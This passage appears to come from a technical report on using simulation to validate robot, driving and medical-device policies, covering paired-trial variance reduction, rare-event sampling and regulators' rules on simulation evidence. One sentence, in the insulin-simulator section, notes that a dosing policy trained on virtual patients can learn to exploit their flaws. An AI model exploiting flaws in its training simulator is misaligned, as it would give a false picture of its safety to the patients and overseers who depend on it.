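The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and its average score across the real objects was 0.25. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the confidence interval was 14% narrower than with real trials alone. By the team's measure, matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more hardware effort. For π0, a general-purpose robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving in hardware effort was over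 20%. Most of the benefit came from the first 500 simulations, after which variation in the differences between paired real and simulated scores limited the precision.

Simulation didn't help when the researchers left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions. The policy's average real score rose to 0.98, and the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to −0.05. The paired differences had a variance of 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014, so no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. A policy that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict, which is a problem because developers hope to release such policies.

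Even a good simulator can disagree with a single real trial by chance. To reduce this noise, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in the real and simulated runs and averaged 20 simulated attempts from starting positions within a 2 cm square.

The additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, which weakens the experiment. In the π0 test with all four positions, simulated scores averaged 0.82 on models of the real objects and 0.77 on the additional objects, so the formula lowers the estimate from the measured 0.825 to about 0.78. If the additional objects were simply harder, that correction is a mistake. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally draw both sets from one large collection, which doesn't yet exist.

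### Giving a weak simulator less weight

SureSim always subtracts the full simulated score. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, first multiply it by a number β, which they set according to how well the simulator predicts reality. With n real results F, their simulated partners G and k further simulated results G′,

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

If β is 1, this is SureSim's formula. If β is 0, it ignores the simulator. Statisticians call G a control variate, meaning a cheap quantity that varies along with the expensive one. The variance of the estimate is

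(1/n) Var(F − βG) + (1/k) β² Var(G)

and the β that minimises it is k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G). In the earlier example, the best β is about 0.74 for Simulator A and 0.12 for Simulator B, so the estimates become 68.5% and 69.8%. Substituting the best β shows that the variance is the variance from real trials alone multiplied by

1 − [k/(k + n)] ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between paired results. With 100 real trials and 10,000 further simulations:

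| Correlation | Variance factor | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 505 |

The factor never exceeds 1, so with the best β a poor simulator doesn't make the estimate less precise. More simulated runs can't reduce the factor below 1 − ρ².

This ρ is calculated across individual trials of one policy. Many published correlations are calculated across the average scores of several policies, so developers can't use them in the formula. *DreamFAR* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.71 between scores from a world model and a real robot across six averages, each for one policy on one task. The world model also tended to score the policies too highly. Paired trials could correct that, but the 0.71 doesn't show how much precision they would add.

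Developers also have to estimate β and the variance from the paired trials, and with few trials the confidence interval can be too narrow. When Badithela and colleagues tested the control-variate intervals, adding simulations could reduce the share that contained the true value. SureSim's intervals are wider in some cases but have a guarantee that holds for any number of trials.

### Cars, a walking robot and a small sample

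Luo, Yang and colleagues tested Sim2Val on real drives that a simulator had reconstructed, with the same policy driving in both. They estimated the car's average distance from the nearest vehicle and from the centre of its lane. Adding simulations reduced the variance of these estimates by between 69.5% and 82.9%. For distance from the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 further simulations were as informative as 807 real drives. The correlation in that case was 0.995, which is probably much higher than developers can expect when the simulator generates a scene instead of reconstructing a real one.

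The easier-to-collect results can also come from sources other than a simulation of the real world. In another test, the team used open-loop scores to make estimates of closed-loop performance more precise. For scenes near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs with these scores gave the same precision as 715 without them.

The method helped much less with a four-legged robot following speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo, Yang and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 paired trials to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, because the 50 training trials could no longer contribute to the estimate. The team says that matching this precision without simulation would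 take 38% more real tests, but that figure compares 200 trials with 145 and leaves out the 50 used for training. With those included, the method took 195 real trials to match the precision of 200 without simulation.

Small tests can also exaggerate the benefit of adding simulation. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated a grasping policy's success rate three times, using 20 paired trials each time. Estimates from the real trials alone had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and adding simulation cut this to 2.6. But simulation and reality agreed in only 41 of the 60 pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. By the formula above, a correlation of that size should reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%, so most of the improvement was probably luck.

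### Doing without pairs

Pairing is often impractical because developers may not know the exact position of every object in a real trial, or their real data may come from an older policy. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the real result from a description or image of the starting scene. The network can learn from data gathered in simulation, with older policies or in other places. The estimate is the network's average prediction over many scenes from the intended conditions of use, plus the average difference between real results and predictions in a few real trials.

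The real trials correct the network's bias, as long as the network wasn't trained on their results. To use every real trial for both training and correction, the team divides the trials into groups and predicts each group's results with a network trained on the other groups.

In one test, X4Val estimated the planning error of a driving policy in Germany with the help of earlier results from the United States. The variance fell by 15 to 20%, which narrows the confidence interval by roughly 10%. In another, it used 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate a sixth, and the variance fell by 38.4%. That test used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving. X4Val also reduced the variance for a real robot stacking blocks. Its network learned from 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy and 100 real ones, and the researchers photographed 200 further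 starting scenes without running the robot.

### What the real trials must represent

All these methods assume that developers draw the real trials at random from the conditions in which they will use the system. Suppose a simulator overstates a robot's success rate by 10 points on rigid objects and 40 points on soft ones, and a fifth of the objects in use are soft. Random trials would show an average error of 16 points. If developers test only rigid objects, they will subtract only 10 points, leaving their estimate 6 points too high. Running more simulations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

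Luo, Yang and colleagues note that developers often collect data in situations they find interesting or dangerous. They then have to weight the results, as in model-free policy evaluation.

Developers also have to finalize the policy before the trials. If they use the same 60 paired trials to compare 50 versions and then report the estimate for the best-scoring one, that estimate tends to be too optimistic because of the optimizer's curse, so they need fresh trials of that version. They also need fresh trials if they tune the simulator to the paired results.

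### Disasters that averages hide

Suppose a car crashes in one of every 10,000 emergencies. In 100 paired trials, there will almost certainly be no real crash, and there may be no simulated one either. If there are no crashes of either kind, the measured correction is zero, and the combined estimate is the simulator's own crash rate.

Seeing no crashes in a few real trials is still weak evidence that the crash rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a crash, developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%.

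*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Cars exactly as safe as the benchmark would fail this test 95% of the time, because they would cause an average of three deaths over that distance. Cars ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time.

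Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough. At the 2 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in 2025, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months. But Waymo changes its software far more often than that, and strictly speaking each change creates a new policy to test.

### Making rare failures common

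Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but running more of them is still slow. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating a probability p with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. For a one-in-a-million crash and a 10% relative error, that is about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. If p(x) is the normal probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the test,

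estimated crash rate = (1/N) × sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that crash

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one encounter in 10,000, and the car hits her in 20% of those cases, so the true crash rate is one in 50,000. If developers make her step out in half of 1,000 simulated runs, they will see about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again one in 50,000. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to produce as many crashes.

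Developers rarely know beforehand which situations are dangerous, so O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search for them. It ran a batch of simulated highway drives, identified those in which the car came closest to a collision, made similar conditions more likely in the next batch, and repeated the process. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used related methods to test OpenPilot, a commercial driving system.

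A related technique breaks a rare event into steps. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives the formula, in which d is the smallest distance between the car and anything else during a run, and d₁, d₂ and so on are shrinking limits:

P(crash) = P(d < d₁) × P(d < d₂ | d < d₁) × P(d < d₃ | d < d₂) × …

If a tenth of runs pass each limit, six steps reach a probability of one in a million, and a program can estimate the probability at each step from a modest number of runs. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry testers reported that they already use such techniques but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

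Some searches aim only to find failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce on a test track. If 90% of a search's runs end in a collision, the search is efficient, but the car may still be very safe. The search may also keep finding the same crash. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore scores a search on how many failures it finds and how realistic and varied they are.

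### When the simulator is wrong about the tail

Importance sampling calculates the simulator's crash rate efficiently, but it doesn't bring that rate closer to the real one. If the simulator assumes that pedestrians step out once in 10,000 encounters and they really do so once in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, however many runs the developers perform. O'Kelly and colleagues say their risk figure is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of traffic behaviour can be estimated from data.

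Small errors about ordinary behaviour can become large errors about rare events. Suppose a simulator assumes that other drivers' reaction times are normally distributed with an average of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds, but the real standard deviation is 0.3 seconds. Suppose also that a certain manoeuvre causes a crash only if the other driver takes longer than 2 seconds.

| | Slower than 1.25 seconds | Slower than 2 seconds |
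|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 15.9% | 0.0032% |
| Reality | 20.2% | 0.043% |

The simulator is off by about a fifth for moderately slow reactions, but the real crash rate is nearly 14 times the simulated rate. Most recorded drivers react in less than 1.25 seconds, so someone comparing typical reactions could easily miss the problem.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report simulated failure rates without evidence that those rates match real ones. One of its examples is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on simulated driving, which adds up failures with no explanation of how its mix of tests relates to real traffic.

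### Putting a limit on the error

One way to allow for errors in the simulated traffic is to resample the recorded data repeatedly, refit the traffic model each time and see how much the crash probability changes. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) do this in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*. They reweight the existing simulated runs instead of repeating them, so the check takes little computation. It covers the uncertainty from limited data, but if the real distribution has a different shape from the one they fit, every refitted model will share the mistake.

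Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the tail is convex, meaning that its curve flattens as it falls, and calculate the highest risk consistent with that assumption. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, instead let users specify what kinds of error in the tail to guard against.

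*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the simulator's. The distance measures how far the simulated values must shift to match the other distribution. The worst-case risk equals the probability, under the simulator's distribution, of a larger set of outcomes that includes near misses as well as failures.

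In the reaction-time example, a distance of 0.05 seconds is just enough to include the real distribution. The worst-case crash rate is then 1.7%, the simulated chance of a reaction slower than about 1.53 seconds. This limit is valid, but it is about 40 times the real rate and 500 times the simulated one, so a developer might reject a manoeuvre that is safe enough. Ahn and colleagues also show that as a failure becomes rarer, its worst-case risk falls much more slowly than its simulated risk, so such limits tend to be least useful for the rarest failures. Their method currently requires normally distributed inputs and a failure region without gaps or dents, and someone still has to choose the distance.

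Developers could instead measure the error directly. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares real and simulated behaviour in N randomly chosen situations and records the largest difference. The chance that a new situation produces a larger one is then at most ε, with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With 59 comparisons, developers can be 95% confident that at most 5% of new situations will show a larger difference than the one recorded. To reduce that 5% to one in a million, they need about 3 million comparisons. The 3/n rule applies here too, so checking a simulator across its rarest conditions can take as many real trials as measuring the rare failure directly.

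Splitting the risk into parts can make the real testing manageable. Roadside cameras can record how often pedestrians step out, without any autonomous cars. Engineers can then use a dummy on a test track to measure how often the car hits someone who does. Measuring a 20% collision rate well takes hundreds of trials rather than millions, and paired simulations can reduce that number further. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) similarly links two tests, using a simple simulator to find the dangerous cases and a more trustworthy one to measure the risk. It suggests that the second test could take place on a proving ground. But both methods can miss a cause of crashes, either because the simple simulator leaves it out or because developers haven't thought of it.

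## What regulators require of simulation evidence

Developers decide for themselves how far to trust a simulator. When they need permission to sell a driverless car or test an insulin pump on patients, a regulator has to make the same decision, usually without having built the simulator or seen it fail.

### The United Nations rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There were two votes because two treaties govern international vehicle rules. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, parties to a 1958 agreement unanimously backed UN Regulation No. 185. Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States,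 China and Canada were among 13 countries that added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to that agreement then considers how much of the text to bring into national law.

Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. Governments have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) issued its notice. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

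The regulation requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs explains that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on this argument, the company's safety management and monitoring after release.

Simulation is one of three sources of test evidence, alongside test tracks and public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent the conditions the car will face. Manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to measure coverage, and assessors check whether the three sources together cover enough. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, a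 stronger claim than the quoted paragraphs support, because they count real-world testing toward the combined result.

Good coverage doesn't make a simulator accurate. A braking simulator with the wrong friction could cover every speed and road surface and still give the wrong stopping distance in every test. Manufacturers therefore also have to show that their test methods are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that this applies to track and road tests as well as simulators, which makes sense because artificial rain can differ greatly from real rain.

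Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. A proposed European Commission explanation of this provision, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let them run these tests virtually, within the simulator's scope and capability. But if an assessor reruns a test in the manufacturer's own simulator, any error in the simulator will affect both results.

Much will depend on how authorities interpret the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt its official guidance in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect.

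### The European Union's credibility assessment

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed rules on simulation evidence for driverless cars. A manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" that covers the items below. The last column applies them to the stopping-distance simulator described earlier.

| Item | What the manufacturer must provide | Example |
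|---|---|---|
| Management | Stored versions of the simulator, with every result traceable to one of them | Which tyre model produced each stopping distance |
| Expertise | Reasons to trust the people who validate and use the simulator | Training records |
| Data | The data behind the simulator, their quality and the fitting procedure | Friction readings and recorded stops |
| Scope | Assumptions, limits and a justification for the accepted error | 30 to 60 km/h, with an error below one metre |
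| Criticality | How much the results influence the car, and the harm if they are wrong | A late stop could kill a pedestrian |
| Verification | Tests of the code, numerical errors and sensitivity to inputs | The effect of longer time steps |
| Validation | Comparisons with reality against a stated threshold | Simulated and real stops |
| Uncertainty | The combined effect of doubtful inputs, parameters and structure | A longer safety margin on wet roads |

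A simulation tool's criticality determines how much of this assessment it needs. Some tools need the full assessment, others need none, and the assessor decides the cases in between.

Manufacturers must estimate the error their modelling assumptions introduce, for example by comparing different types of model. Comparing a simulator without a brake delay to one with a delay could reveal the error that fitting the friction had hidden. Manufacturers must also add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty in the results.

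Other provisions are weaker. The manufacturer proposes the accuracy threshold and can validate separate parts, the whole simulator or some combination. The text therefore doesn't always require comparing the assembled simulator with a real car. The authority reviews the documents and can choose whether to carry out physical tests of the complete simulator.

One requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. The simulator that was right at 50 km/h, for example, was wrong at 100 km/h. The requirement to define the limits within which the simulator may be used is more realistic.

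Simulation is only part of the EU approval. The car also has to pass physical tests, which can reveal both missed dangers and false alarms. In one, it has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h. In another, it must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, like a small branch.

After a car's release, its manufacturer must report serious incidents without delay and show every year that the car's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before release. These reports could reveal that a simulator made the car look too safe, but only after the car was in use.

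In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited production of cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The previous limit for driverless cars was 1,500 registrations per type each year. The amendment added tests for parking but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

### Virtual patients in place of animals

Medicine provides an older example of a regulator accepting simulated trials. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, while too much can lower it enough to cause unconsciousness or death. In an "artificial pancreas", an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to set the dose a pump delivers.

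Until 2008, developers normally tested such algorithms on animals before trying them on people. That year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, known as UVA/Padova, as a substitute for those animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues described the simulator in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). It also simulates the errors of specific glucose sensors and insulin delivery by specific pumps.

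The underlying equations describe how glucose enters the blood from a meal and the liver, and how insulin helps remove it. Researchers had developed them by using chemical tracers to follow glucose through the bodies of 204 people without diabetes. The team then adapted the equations to type 1 diabetes and gave each virtual patient different parameters to cover the variation seen in real patients. The simulated changes in glucose after meals resembled those of real patients.

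The simulator had to be a better guide than the animal trials it replaced, which is a much easier standard to meet than reproducing human metabolism exactly. A few animals can't represent the differences between a small child and an adult, while the simulator can quickly test an algorithm on all 300 virtual patients. Human trials still followed, so if the simulator was wrong about an algorithm, people would first use it under medical supervision, before the device went on sale.

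The 2008 version left out several things that matter to dosing, including changes in a patient's sensitivity to insulin during the day. Suppose an algorithm learns that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so it gives her two units to bring her from 200 to 100. If she is 40% more sensitive at that hour, her glucose falls to 60, below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood glucose. This error would not appear in the simulator, because the virtual patient's sensitivity stays the same all day.

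The developers submitted a new version to the FDA in 2013. It simulated low glucose better and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In 2014, Visentin and colleagues compared this version with 96 post-meal glucose records from 24 patients and found it could reproduce them. A later version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Exercise, illness and stress remain hard to represent.

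The FDA accepted the simulator for one purpose, testing insulin-dosing algorithms before human trials, though researchers who train dosing policies often describe it as FDA-approved. That acceptance doesn't show that a policy trained on the virtual patients would be safe for a real patient, because over millions of simulated days the policy can learn to exploit the virtual patients' flaws.

### More evidence for riskier uses

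In November 2023, the FDA published general guidance on the credibility of simulations in applications for medical devices. A company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how the simulation will help answer it. It then assesses model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The higher these two factors are, the stronger the evidence of credibility needs to be.

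For example, a company might simulate how often an insulin pump's software lets glucose fall too low. The simulation has little influence if the company uses the results only to decide which settings to try first in a closely supervised trial. If the results would replace part of the trial, their influence is high and an error could kill someone, so a simulator that is acceptable for the first use might not be acceptable for the second.

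The guidance describes eight kinds of evidence, including tests of the code, laboratory experiments, and comparisons with living subjects or whole groups of patients. It distinguishes how well a model matches the data used to fit it from how well it matches new data. Companies don't need all eight kinds, and the guidance's recommendations aren't legally binding.

It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes those that rely purely on machine learning, so it would not cover a world model. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar procedure, also based on influence and consequence, for AI models that support decisions about drugs.

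### Spaceflight after *Columbia*

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the program. Crater predicted deep damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the program usually overestimated damage. The foam had hit the edge of the wing, which was made of a different material from the tiles. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

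A more accurate program might have helped, but so might a clear warning that nobody had tested Crater on a similar impact. The standard, first issued in 2008, requires such warnings. Anyone who presents simulation results for a critical decision must report whether the simulator missed its acceptance criteria or ran outside its limits, and must either give the uncertainty of the results or state plainly that they have no estimate.

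The 2008 version grades eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, input data quality, the simulator's record in earlier uses and the qualifications of the people involved. As in the FDA's approach, the required effort depends on how serious the decision is and how much the simulation influences it.

### Weapons and adversaries

The US Defense Department's 2024 instruction, described earlier, requires a simulator to be accredited for each intended use. The department's separate policy on autonomous weapons, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Senior officials must also approve weapons outside certain exempt categories before formal development and again before use in the field.

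Adversaries make validation harder because they look for situations in which a system's software fails. A pedestrian may react to a car in a way the simulator didn't predict, but she isn't trying to make the car fail. A simulator that is accurate in 99% of situations may be a poor guide if an enemy can create the other 1%.

Simulation is sometimes the only practical way to test a weapon against many modern defences at once. For the F-35, a fighter with a human pilot, the US Department of Defense required 64 simulated missions because its test ranges couldn't reproduce enough of those defences. Building and validating the simulator took years longer than planned. Pilots completed the missions in September 2023, and the department approved full-rate production the following March. Hundreds of the aircraft were already in service by then, so the validation, though thorough, came too late to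 inform the decision to build them.

### Who judges, and what an update changes

| Regime | Who judges | Comparison with reality | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, driverless cars | A government approval authority | Parts of the simulator, the whole or both | Each release needs documentation, but earlier results can carry over |
| FDA, medical devices | The agency's reviewers | Laboratory, animal or human data suited to the use | A significant change to a device usually needs a new review, unless the FDA has authorised a plan for it |
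| NASA | Programme managers and technical authorities within NASA | Data as close as possible to the intended use | Engineers must control versions and report use outside the tested limits |
| Defense Department | Officials within the department | Data suited to the use, plus realistic trials of autonomous weapons | A new simulator version needs checking, and changed weapon software needs retesting |

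The EU and the FDA judge evidence from outside companies. NASA and the Defense Department often judge simulators for their own projects, so the officials who decide may be under pressure to keep a project on schedule. The United States has no equivalent to the EU's approval of driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can act afterwards through recalls.

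If a software update makes a vehicle pulse its brakes, like the policy described earlier, a simulator validated with smooth braking may give wrong results. The simulator's version records and other documents would still be in order, and the EU's credibility assessment doesn't explicitly require a new comparison in this case.

Learned simulators fit these rules poorly too. The EU's definition of a model is broad enough to include a world model, but verification requires checking the code against a written description, and a network trained on video has no written law of motion. The five-level ladder for world models would require evidence better suited to them, but it is only a proposal.

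### The charge of rewarding paperwork

Critics of such rules can point out that most items in the EU table are documents. A company with a mediocre simulator could satisfy the assessor if it had excellent records, trained staff and a generous error threshold, while a small company with a more accurate simulator could fail because of poor records. The EU rules even forbid the authority to replace the manufacturer's judgement of expertise with its own. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer also proposes the coverage targets.

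The officials who write vehicle rules are considering whether to allow virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in many other vehicle regulations, but they have not settled some of the hardest questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists what they still had to agree on after a workshop in May, including uncertainties, safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills that auditors need. A later GlobalAutoRegs summary still lists all four as outstanding. These points largely determine whether an assessor can tell if a well-documented simulator is also accurate.

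Defenders of the rules reply that no single accuracy limit would suit every use, so somebody has to justify a limit for each one. The AAMVA (2026), which represents US vehicle administrators, supported the draft UN rules because they emphasised performance over prescriptive requirements.

Companies also have an incentive to optimise for a fixed test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. US regulators announced in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A published list of simulated scenarios would be even easier to exploit, because developers could train a policy on it millions of times.

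Documents can also prevent accidents. It would have been useful to give the managers who relied on Crater a record of its limits. Investigators also need records of versions and data to work out why a dangerous car passed its simulated tests.

These replies justify flexible limits and careful records, but not making an independent comparison with reality optional. An authority could choose scenarios at random from the range the manufacturer claims, have the manufacturer submit its simulated results first, and then run the same scenarios on a track. If it ran 59 scenarios and the simulator stayed within the agreed error limit in all of them, the earlier calculation would give 95% confidence that the simulator meets the limit in at least 95% of that range. The manufacturer couldn't tune the simulator to match the track results, and good documentation wouldn't help an inaccurate simulator pass.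 Authorities could start this without new legislation, because the EU rules already allow them to run physical tests. The tests would reveal little about the rarest dangers, for which the authority would still depend on the manufacturer's analysis and on reports from the road.
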